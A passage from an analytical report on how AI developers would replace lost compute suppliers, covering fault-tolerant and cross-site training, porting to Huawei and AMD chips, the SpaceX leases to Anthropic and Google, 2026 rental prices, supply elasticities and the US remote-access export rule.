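Meta's solution is to train with 10 to 20 replicas of several thousand chips each and let one drop out while the others continue. A repaired replica copies the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which it has the same parameters as the rest. This raised the useful share of time to 80 percent and, in a single experiment with 98,000 chips, reduced the interruption from 10 minutes to 3. Meta tested the effect on the model with only 256 chips, where the failures made training a little less steady but hardly changed the final result.

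Google does something similar. According to its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), a failure delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and training continues at about 97 percent of normal speed while engineers repair the affected group of chips. *SPARe* (2026) adds redundant computation so that a failure destroys less work. In a simulation with 600,000 H100s, this shortened training time by 40 to 50 percent.

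Engineers developed these methods for broken hardware, but they also help when a supplier withdraws. Software that can continue without a replica for a few minutes can also continue without it for months, though the run then permanently uses fewer machines.

### Three ways to lose a tenth of the chips

The length of a run follows from the product given earlier for the number of operations:

duration = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak achieved)

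Suppose a run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about thirteen times as many as Llama 3 405B. The developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly an H100 doing sixteen-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of peak, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and finishes the run in about 145 days. With 90,000 chips, the run takes about 161 days. If the developer starts with 100,000 chips and loses 10,000 halfway through the run, it takes about 153 days.

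The fraction of peak has to include the time when the cluster is not training. Chips that reach 50 percent of their peak while training, and train 80 percent of the time, average 40 percent overall. If they trained only 44 percent of the time, as in Meta's cluster before the change, they would average 22 percent, and the run would take 263 days. At this scale, good recovery software can save far more time than losing a tenth of the chips would add.

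The estimate of 161 days also assumes that the remaining 90,000 chips work as efficiently as before. Their efficiency depends on which chips are gone. Suppose the run has 20 replicas of 5,000 chips each.

If a leasing company owned one server in every ten throughout the cluster and withdrew them all, each replica would lose 500 chips and none could continue. Engineers would have to regroup the remaining chips into 18 complete replicas and restart from a checkpoint. Some of the new replicas might have to span several buildings. In Meta's network, the delay between chips in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack, so these replicas would be slower and the run could take longer than 161 days.

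If the 10,000 chips formed a separate site, the developer would lose exactly two replicas. The other 18 could continue after a short interruption or, with older software, after a restart. Each would have to process more data per step to keep the batch the same size, so a step would take about 22 seconds instead of 20. The simple estimate describes this case best.

Now suppose that the developer's 100,000 chips are spread over one site with 10,000 and ninety sites with 1,000 each. Only the large site can hold a 5,000-chip replica, so the run has to take place there. Losing that site would again remove a tenth of the fleet, but this time the run would stop. The other 90,000 chips could train a smaller model or serve users, but they could continue this run only if engineers divided the model across sites, which are connected by much slower links. Real fleets are less extreme, but in this example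 the supplier of the large site is a bottleneck supplier, even if it rents out ordinary chips.

### Training across distant sites

A developer could avoid depending on one large site by combining several, but this is difficult because the sites have to exchange gradients at every step. With two bytes for each of two trillion parameters, a replica has to send about 4 terabytes every 20 seconds, or at least 1.6 terabits per second. Companies with their own fibre between data centres can send data at this rate. Meta connects neighbouring buildings and keeps each replica within one of them, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously across several data centres.

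Sites joined by slower links have to exchange less data. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes a version that doesn't have to wait for every site. The model is divided into 24 pieces, and each site sends a different piece after every step. A central program combines whatever has arrived and returns the result while the sites continue training. This needs about a hundredth of the usual data traffic.

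The team simulated failures in very large clusters and calculated how much of the available computing time went into useful training.

| Simulated chips | Synchronous, full restart after a failure | Synchronous, can continue with fewer chips | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 2,400,000 | 18% | 40% | 80% |

These figures assume that each chip fails once a year, more than three times as often as in Meta's 100,000-chip cluster, so they probably exaggerate the advantage. Model quality did not drop noticeably. A 5-billion-parameter model trained in eight groups with 1.2 million simulated chips averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 69.7 for one trained synchronously under the same failures.

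In another experiment, chips at other locations joined and left the training run of a 2-billion-parameter model, much as a small supplier's might. The extra chips were available for half of the computation. When they increased the number of chips by 25 percent, the new method finished in 90 percent of the original time, the shortest time possible with those extra chips. Synchronous training took 7 percent longer than without them, because it had to copy the model to the new chips and exchange gradients over slower connections. A small, distant supplier may therefore contribute nothing to a synchronous run, in which case losing it would not slow the run. With the new method, the supplier would contribute its full share, and the run would slow by that share if it left.

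This may not work as well for frontier models. The largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, and the largest training run used about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 145-day example. But the results got closer to those of synchronous training as the models grew.

### Mixing different chips in one run

Replacement chips may be slower than the ones the developer lost. In a synchronous run, the faster chips have to wait unless engineers give the slower ones less work. The DeepMind team tested mixed chips with eight groups, half on one generation of Google's TPUs and half on another. The slowest group was 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of random variation. When the central program waited for all eight groups, they spent 84 percent of their time on useful work. When it waited only briefly for late results, this rose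 to 100 percent, and the 2-billion-parameter model scored about the same on tests. Without even the brief wait, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7, so continuing without slow machines can damage the model if engineers do it carelessly.

Chips from different makers also need a way to exchange results. Nvidia's communication software works with Nvidia chips and Huawei's with Huawei chips, and earlier attempts to connect different makes were either slow or hard to adapt to new chips, according to *HetCCL* (2026). A simple solution is to send the data through the servers' ordinary processors, but this takes longer. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes a direct connection between AMD and Nvidia chips, with which a mixed cluster trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters at up to 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia cluster.

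*H2* (2025) combined four types of chip in clusters of more than 1,000 chips and trained a model with 100 billion parameters. The mixed cluster was up to 16 percent faster than the sum of the speeds that each type of chip achieved alone. This is possible because engineers can give each type of chip the parts of the model that suit its memory and speed.

These tests lost little efficiency, and some lost none. But they used at most a few thousand chips, and engineers had prepared for the tests in advance. A developer that lost a supplier in the middle of a run would have to do this preparation first, and most of it is getting the model to run well on the new chips.

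### Moving to another maker's chips

A model's calculations consist of many separate operations, each of which needs a small program, called a kernel, written for the chip that runs it. Nvidia's chips use software called CUDA for this, Google's TPUs use XLA, Amazon's Trainium uses Neuron, and Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN. Developers usually write their models in a more general framework, such as PyTorch or JAX, which can in principle produce kernels for all of these chips. But new models often contain unusual operations, for which the general frameworks produce slow kernels or none.

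Huawei has its own version of nearly every layer of Nvidia's software, as *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains. But its version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users, has only some of the original's features, which vary by release. Training is harder still, because it also requires calculating gradients and synchronizing thousands of chips.

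The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote many of its own kernels for its V4 models, released in April 2026. Without them, the design would have required hundreds of small separate operations, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek tested its method for exchanging data between experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but published only the CUDA version.

Different chips can also give slightly different results for the same calculation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. DeepSeek made its kernels add in a fixed order so that engineers could repeat a step exactly and find the cause of a sudden rise in the error. Engineers usually can't repeat a step exactly after the run moves to another type of chip. The small differences are mostly harmless, but they make real faults harder to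 find. In August 2025, Anthropic changed how its Claude models choose the next word and exposed a fault in the compiler for Google's TPUs. Parts of the calculation used different precision, and the models sometimes missed the most likely word. This affected responses to users, not training, but a similar fault could spoil weeks of a training run.

Machines also differ in their networks. Nvidia's GB200 systems connect 72 chips by very fast links, Amazon's Trainium2 systems 64, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its latest TPUs in one group. Engineers divide a model to suit these sizes, and a division that works well on one system can leave another system's chips waiting for data. For the largest V4 model, DeepSeek calculated that the links must carry at least one byte for every 6,144 operations to keep the exchange between experts from slowing the chips down.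 A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second therefore needs about 163 gigabytes per second.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, shows how much retuning can matter. The team further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. With existing open-source settings, the chips ran at 11.67 percent of their peak computing speed. Communication took more than half of the time, and the model's unusual attention operations used about a quarter of the computing time while leaving most of the hardware they ran on idle. The team divided the model differently, coordinated the Ascend chips better with the servers' ordinary processors, and rewrote the slowest kernels. These changes raised the figure to 34.22 percent, so the same job would have taken 2.9 times as long without them.

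The work took no more than about three months, since DeepSeek released the model in April and the team published its results in July. By early June, the Shenzhen government had announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had done this kind of further training (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Training the model from the beginning is a much larger task that requires many more operations and more time without serious faults.

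The parameters are numbers that any chip with enough memory can load, so a developer that already has good software for another type of chip can continue from a checkpoint after some testing. If it has to write that software first, it might need most of the run's remaining time. Losing an unusual chip is therefore less disruptive than losing the main one. If OpenAI lost its AMD chips from TensorWave, for example, it could move the work to Nvidia chips, for which it already has mature software. Moving a run from Nvidia chips to a type the developer has hardly used would be much harder.

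### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's attempt to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is the best-known example of this harder move. Chinese authorities encouraged the switch after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. The Financial Times reported that August, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. According to the newspaper, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed its planned May release.

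DeepSeek probably trained its V4 models on Nvidia chips too. In February 2026, a US official said the company had used Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. The official did not explain how the government knew, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

Technical evidence followed in November, when Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a program fills the model with random numbers, arranged partly according to how many processor cores the chip has. A few of these numbers hardly change during training. DePue searched for the starting conditions that would reproduce them and found that both V4 models matched Blackwell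 chips. DeepSeek's earlier V3 matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which agrees with DeepSeek's account. For the smaller V4 model, a real Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows DePue tested, while an H100 could not reproduce them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

This method identifies the chips on which DeepSeek started training the models, and the company could have switched to others afterwards, though that would be surprising after the problems of 2025. By mid-November, no outside group had repeated all the tests on real chips, but the finding agrees with the official's statement. DePue estimates from the model's size and the amount of training data that the larger V4 model needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. DeepSeek therefore needed far fewer chips to avoid the move to Huawei than a frontier training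 run uses.

Other companies have done better with Chinese chips. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained its own 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent of their peak performance. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no sign that it used Nvidia hardware. Large-scale training without Nvidia is therefore possible, at least for companies that design the model and its software for other chips from the start. But Chinese chipmakers still had more success with running models than with training them, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

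DeepSeek now plans to try again by training its V5 model on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which cites a Chinese financial newspaper. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the newer Ascend 950 as the main chip. If DeepSeek succeeds, the move to Huawei chips will have taken about two years from the first failed attempt, several times as long as the 145-day run.

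## Where a developer finds replacement capacity

A developer that replaces lost chips with more of the same kind avoids the engineering work that delayed DeepSeek, but it still has to find the chips. It can take them from its own less important work, rent them from another company, or wait for new ones. Renting was much harder in some months of 2026 than in others.

### Taking machines from other work

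Training the next big model takes up only part of a developer's computing power. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and half for research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI. R&D had a larger share in 2024, and most of that year's R&D compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs for released models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. Anthropic uses an even smaller share of its compute for customers. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models.

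Suppose a developer uses 50 percent of its chips to serve users, 40 percent for experiments and 10 percent for a final training run. A supplier then withdraws 5 percent of the chips, all of which were being used for the run. If the developer could not reassign any other chips, the run would lose half of its capacity. If it reassigns chips from experiments, the run stays at full size and the experiments shrink by an eighth.

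A developer that loses some computing power can choose which work to cut, and it will usually cut the work it values least. A company with more ideas than it has chips to run them always has some experiment or product that it barely chose to run, and it can cancel that one first. The final training run is among its highest priorities, because it has spent months on experiments to prepare for the run and expects to earn money from the result.

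OpenAI made this kind of choice in the spring of 2026, when it announced the end of Sora, its video-generation app. It did so partly to free compute for coding and business products built on a new model, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report. Other companies' software was sending OpenAI's models 15 billion tokens per minute by the end of March, up from 6 billion in October. No supplier had cut OpenAI off, but a company that loses chips has to make the same decision as one whose demand outgrows them. OpenAI could not free all of Sora's machines at once, because it planned to close the app on 26 April but keep serving business customers' software until September.

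Experiments are easier to cancel than a product with customers, but cancelling them slows the next model even if the current run finishes on time. It can also lead researchers to leave. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. People familiar with the matter said Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, also complained that long-term research got too little compute.

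### Machines the run cannot use

Some of a developer's machines are poor substitutes for the ones it lost. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, belongs to SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. SpaceX planned to join it with two other sites more than ten miles away and train its Grok models on all three together. The plan failed, according to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, which relays a Bloomberg report, because data took too long to travel between the sites, the network equipment was out of date, and Colossus 1 contained several generations of Nvidia chips, so the faster ones had to wait for the slower ones.

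The chips in Colossus reportedly reached about 11 percent of their peak speed, compared with about 40 percent at competing labs. At those rates, a developer that used Colossus 1 as a reserve for its training run would get only as much training from its 220,000 chips as from about 60,000 in a better cluster. SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic, which said it would use it mainly to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

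Contracts also limit how much computing power a developer can move to a training run. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting those machines would raise OpenAI's total computing power by about a quarter. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the machines, so it could not use them for training. Google controls its own machines, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which has promised much of that share to outside customers.

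Even if no contract prevents it, a developer that diverts chips from serving users may lose those users. Anthropic was already short of chips to serve its users in early 2026. Over the 90 days to 8 April, its service for other companies' software was available 98.95 percent of the time, meaning it was down for almost 23 hours. The usual standard of 99.99 percent allows 13 minutes of downtime. The founder of Retool, a software company, told the Wall Street Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had switched to OpenAI because of the outages.

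### Renting during the shortage

If OpenAI had lost 5 percent of its fleet at the end of 2025, it would have needed about 87,000 H100-equivalents to replace it. By Epoch AI's estimates, users other than the five largest labs had between 6 and 10 million in operation, so OpenAI would have had to obtain roughly 1 to 1.5 percent of them. Most of those chips were already under contract, so even with its money, OpenAI would have had to outbid the current users or wait for their contracts to end.

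Outbidding other customers became more expensive in 2026. The rental price of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in the two months to April, according to an index by the data company Ornn, cited by The Decoder. CoreWeave began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers instead of one-year ones. By October, cloud companies often wanted up to 30 percent of the money in advance, and the price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen by 60 percent in a year. Some of the capacity that suppliers promised never appeared. Arcee, a small AI developer, lost a deal for both money and compute when the data centre was delayed.

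Large developers had trouble too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for chips earlier in the year, and Meta decided not to provide any for the time being, Hindustan Times reports. SpaceX looked for outside machines to serve its users so that it could use more of its own for training. Musk told investors in October that SpaceX had found none available, whether new Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainiums or old H100s, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Musk rents out compute and benefits when investors believe it is scarce, but his account is consistent with that month's prices and contract terms.

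In a market like this, the elasticity of substitution between two cloud companies' Nvidia chips is a poor guide to whether a developer can replace one company's chips with the other's, because even if the chips are identical, someone else is using the replacements.

### SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google

Anthropic did find a large supplier in this market when it agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a newer site, Colossus 2, from SpaceX. Under the terms in SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion per month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The final prospectus, from June, lists about 325,000 Nvidia chips and allows notice only after the first three months. The price works out to about $5.30 per chip per hour.

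Anthropic and SpaceX then enlarged their agreement. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's filings with the prospectus Anthropic filed in October. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion per month from December 2026. Either side can give notice from January 2027 under one agreement and from March 2027 under the other, so Anthropic could lose the first machines in April 2027.

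Google's smaller lease costs $920 million per month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to SpaceX's filing as reported in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. It covers 110,000 Nvidia chips with processors, memory and other parts, at about $11.50 per chip per hour. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice, according to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*.

SpaceX is a minority supplier to both companies by some measures, but losing it would affect them very differently. The chips Google rents from SpaceX come to only 5 or 6 percent of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025, even if each counts as two and a half H100s. Google rents them for Gemini Enterprise, its service for businesses, until it has enough capacity of its own. Losing them would probably mean tighter limits for those customers and no change to training.

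SpaceX accounts for about 15 percent of Anthropic's promised spending over the coming years, but a far larger share of the compute Anthropic was due to have at the end of 2026. SpaceX's new monthly fee adds up to $9.3 billion per quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute from all its suppliers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

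#### If SpaceX withdrew

SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, wanted the short notice period. Musk wrote in May that he had told Anthropic "we might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). In a July social-media post, he promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’* (2026). The contract does not include this promise.

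The 90-day notice period would protect a training run that was already well advanced. If SpaceX gave notice after day 55 of the 145-day run described earlier, the run would finish before Anthropic lost the machines. With earlier notice, Anthropic would have three months to rearrange its work. It could move the run to other machines and make up for the lost capacity by restoring the limits on customers' use of Claude that it relaxed when it got Colossus 1.

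Anthropic also has new capacity on order. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that AMD is due to provide up to two gigawatts, with the first gigawatt arriving in the first half of 2027, and that TeraWulf, a data-centre company, is due to provide another 401 megawatts. If these machines arrive on time, they could take over some of the work done on SpaceX's. But Anthropic ordered them to expand its capacity, so it would still have less compute than it had planned.

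SpaceX could also use the notice period to raise its price. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX might end the contract during a worse shortage and charge two or three times as much, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic e SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic would then keep the machines at a higher price.

Most of Anthropic's other agreements are harder to leave. About 80 percent of the $518 billion it had promised suppliers by September was non-cancelable or payable whether or not it used the machines, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. These terms mostly protect the suppliers' income, but some suppliers are bound too. Broadcom, for example, can't end its leases unless Anthropic defaults, so Anthropic is less exposed to a change of mind at Broadcom than at SpaceX.

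#### If Anthropic withdrew

SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity Anthropic uses "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or could run SpaceX's own models. SpaceX was explaining why it did not have to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to make Anthropic sound replaceable. If Bloomberg is right that Anthropic is the unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts, it brought in about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

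A small test of the claim came in late November, when the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips. According to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, SpaceX was already offering the chips to others for early 2027 at about $5 per hour, compared with a market price of $6.53. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had commented. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the lease amounted to about 4 percent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, and probably a much smaller share a year later.

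It is not clear how much more Anthropic means to give up. Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely rent more from SpaceX, perhaps another 10 gigawatts. According to Infobae, a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts that circulated online that month said the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027, but neither company confirmed it. If SemiAnalysis is right about the H200s, Anthropic was willing to give up a small part of its compute only weeks after Musk had found nothing to rent.

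### The price falls of November

Anthropic's decision came as rental prices were falling. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Ornn's index for the B300, a recent Blackwell chip, dropped 24 percent from mid-October to late November. The index for the H200 fell 16 percent from early November, and the one for the B200, another Blackwell chip, fell about 9 percent. SpaceX also cut its prices for small clusters.

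| Time in 2026 | Chip and kind of price | Dollars per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| February | Blackwell, Ornn index | 2.75 |
| April | Blackwell, Ornn index | 4.08 |
| November, before the cut | Blackwell, SpaceX's asking price for small clusters | 15.00–15.50 |
| Late November | Blackwell, SpaceX's asking price for small clusters | 10.00–12.00 |
| Late November | H200, Ornn index | 6.53 |
| Late November | H200, SpaceX's asking price for early 2027 | about 5.00 |

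The index records actual deals, while an asking price is one seller's offer, so the two are hard to compare. Compute had become easier to find, but it was still expensive. Even after November's price falls, an H200 cost more than a newer Blackwell chip had in April.

Several causes probably worked together. Large numbers of new Nvidia chips were due in 2027, and SpaceX, which had many short leases, wanted to fill its machines before those chips arrived. JPMorgan had forecast that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A new US rule was also expected to free some chips that Chinese companies had been using in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis did not think demand was weakening, according to *Musk*, a German summary of an Investing.com report.

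The lower prices may have done little for anyone who needed a large training cluster. Musk said that rents were rising for big clusters with fast connections and falling only for batches of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). He was again describing a market in which he sells, but the difference is plausible because a single replica of a frontier model can need thousands of closely connected chips. Small batches still help indirectly if a developer uses them to serve customers and moves its own large cluster to training, as SpaceX had tried to do in October.

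Price alone would rarely stop a large developer. Replacing 10,000 Blackwell chips for 90 days takes 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $324 million at SpaceX's price before the cut, or 6 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. After the cut, it would cost between $216 million and $259 million. The developer could afford either amount, so the supplier it lost would count as marginal as long as someone had 10,000 suitable chips to rent. In October, the developer might have found none at any price.

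### Waiting for new machines

If a developer can't rent the capacity it needs, it has to buy or build it. Epoch AI has estimated how long each step takes, mostly from examples up to 2025.

| Source of compute | Time from decision to use |
|---|---|
| Renting hundreds or a few thousand chips | almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about half a year |
| Building a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
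| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expanding an existing chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

The estimate for renting was too optimistic for much of 2026. Some of the other estimates can be too pessimistic, since xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days. But even buying chips usually takes longer than a 145-day run, so a developer that loses machines halfway through can't count on replacements ordered afterwards to arrive in time.

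A developer that loses a supplier can use machines it has already ordered. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so new machines arrive throughout the year. A fleet that quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, grows by about 12 percent per month and makes up a 5 percent loss in two weeks. The developer had other plans for those machines, so its fleet stays 5 percent smaller than intended, which puts it two weeks behind schedule. If the fleet only doubles every year, the delay is almost four weeks.

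This depends on who provides the growth. A supplier with 5 percent of today's machines might be due to deliver a quarter of next year's, and losing it would set the developer back by far more than two weeks. Epoch AI expects growth to slow as projects get bigger, because each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to build time. A developer whose fleet grows more slowly would need longer to recover from the same loss.

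### When the supplier sells a service

Some suppliers sell access to finished models instead of chips. Meta was buying access to Google's Gemini models for content moderation and scam detection because they did these tasks better than its own Llama models. *Sold Out* reports, without giving a source, that Google told Meta in March 2026 that it could not provide all the capacity Meta wanted. Several of Meta's internal projects suffered, and the company told employees to use fewer tokens.

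Google was short of compute itself, which is why it rented chips from SpaceX. It had not singled Meta out, since it also tightened the limits for ordinary Gemini subscribers.

Meta adapted by moving its moderation and safety work to Muse Spark, its own newer model. This differed from renting the same Nvidia chip elsewhere because Meta needed a model that was good enough at the task, and developing one from scratch would have taken much longer than finding a new cloud company. Meta also had to run Muse Spark on chips it owned or rented, so losing part of a service left it with less compute for everything else. A company without its own model would have had to ask another developer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were short of compute that spring.

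## Barring one customer compared with removing machines from use

A developer that loses a supplier can replace the machines only if someone else has machines to offer, which depends partly on what happens to the lost ones. If a fire destroys a data centre or a government shuts it down, nobody can use its machines, and the world's supply of compute shrinks. This is *removing capacity*. Keeping a factory from making chips has the same effect a little later. If a government only forbids the data centre to serve one company, someone else can rent the machines. This is *barring a customer*, and it mostly changes who uses the compute.

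### What a removal does to the total supply

When machines go out of use, compute becomes more expensive. Buyers respond by using less, and the remaining suppliers respond by offering more. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers reduce their use when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which suppliers increase what they offer. The price rises until the two responses together make up for the missing machines, and the part that buyers give up is the lasting fall in supply:

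lasting fall = amount removed × elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

Suppose the world has 12 million H100-equivalents in operation and loses 300,000 of them, or 2.5 percent. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply is 0.25, each 1 percent rise in price closes 0.75 percentage points of the gap, so the price has to rise by about 3.3 percent. Suppliers then add 100,000 H100-equivalents, replacing a third of the loss, and buyers use 200,000 fewer than before.

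These elasticities are only illustrative. The elasticity of supply makes a large difference to the result, and it depends on how long suppliers have had to react.

| Elasticity of supply | Possible situation | Part of the removal that lasts, if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factories sold out, no idle machines | 100% |
| 0.05 | Factories sold out, some old machines return to service | 91% |
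| 0.25 | Factories have a little spare capacity | 67% |
| 1 | Factories have had time to expand | 33% |
| 2 | New factories have opened | 20% |

In 2026 the market was near the top of this table, because factories and packaging lines were sold out and expanding them takes much longer than a training run. So if machines are removed from use, nearly all of the lost computing power stays lost during the run. Owners can add capacity quickly only by keeping old chips running longer than they had planned.

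The formula gives the fall in total compute, but not who ends up with less. A rich developer whose data centre burns down can outbid a university or start-up for other machines, leaving the smaller buyer with less compute. Removing a particular developer's machines therefore reduces total compute, but it is an unreliable way to hold that developer back.

### What barring a customer does

If a supplier is barred from serving one customer, its machines remain available to others, and the price for everyone else falls slightly until other buyers take them. The barred customer bears the whole loss unless it can rent elsewhere. If only one supplier has to turn it away, the customer may switch to another supplier while some of that supplier's customers take the machines it left, though it would have to move its work.

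Barring a customer can also reduce the total over several years, because suppliers that lose a customer have less reason to build. The same reasoning gives the size of the reduction: the lost demand × elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply). If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply is 0.25, the total falls by a third of the barred customer's demand. While factories are sold out, the reduction is close to zero, because other buyers want every chip that the barred customer would have used. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, applied this logic to adding customers when it considered a proposal to sell Nvidia's B30A chip to China. It argued that customers in the United States and elsewhere would get fewer chips if manufacturers could not keep up with demand.

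A barred customer may also pay for production that would not otherwise exist. If Chinese companies that can't rent Nvidia chips finance more Chinese chip factories, the world could end up with more compute than before.

### The US rule on remote access

The United States has recently barred a large group of customers, Chinese companies, from much of the world's best hardware. Its export controls had long kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, but these companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models, and Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's planned capacity for five to seven years.

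The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this practice. The bureau administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, and its rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a US licence if they know that the data centre provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from certain places. These are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, plus Macau. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

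#### How low the threshold is

The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 working at eight bits has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so 12 million units is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) also implies about 15,800 units per H100, since it equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s.

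Running at 40 percent of their peak speed for sixteen-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would need about four years to train Llama 3 405B and more than fifty years to complete the 145-day run described earlier. The threshold equals about 330 of the newer B200s. Going by Will DePue's estimate, that many B200s would have needed one to two years to train even DeepSeek's larger V4 model. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 45 times the threshold.

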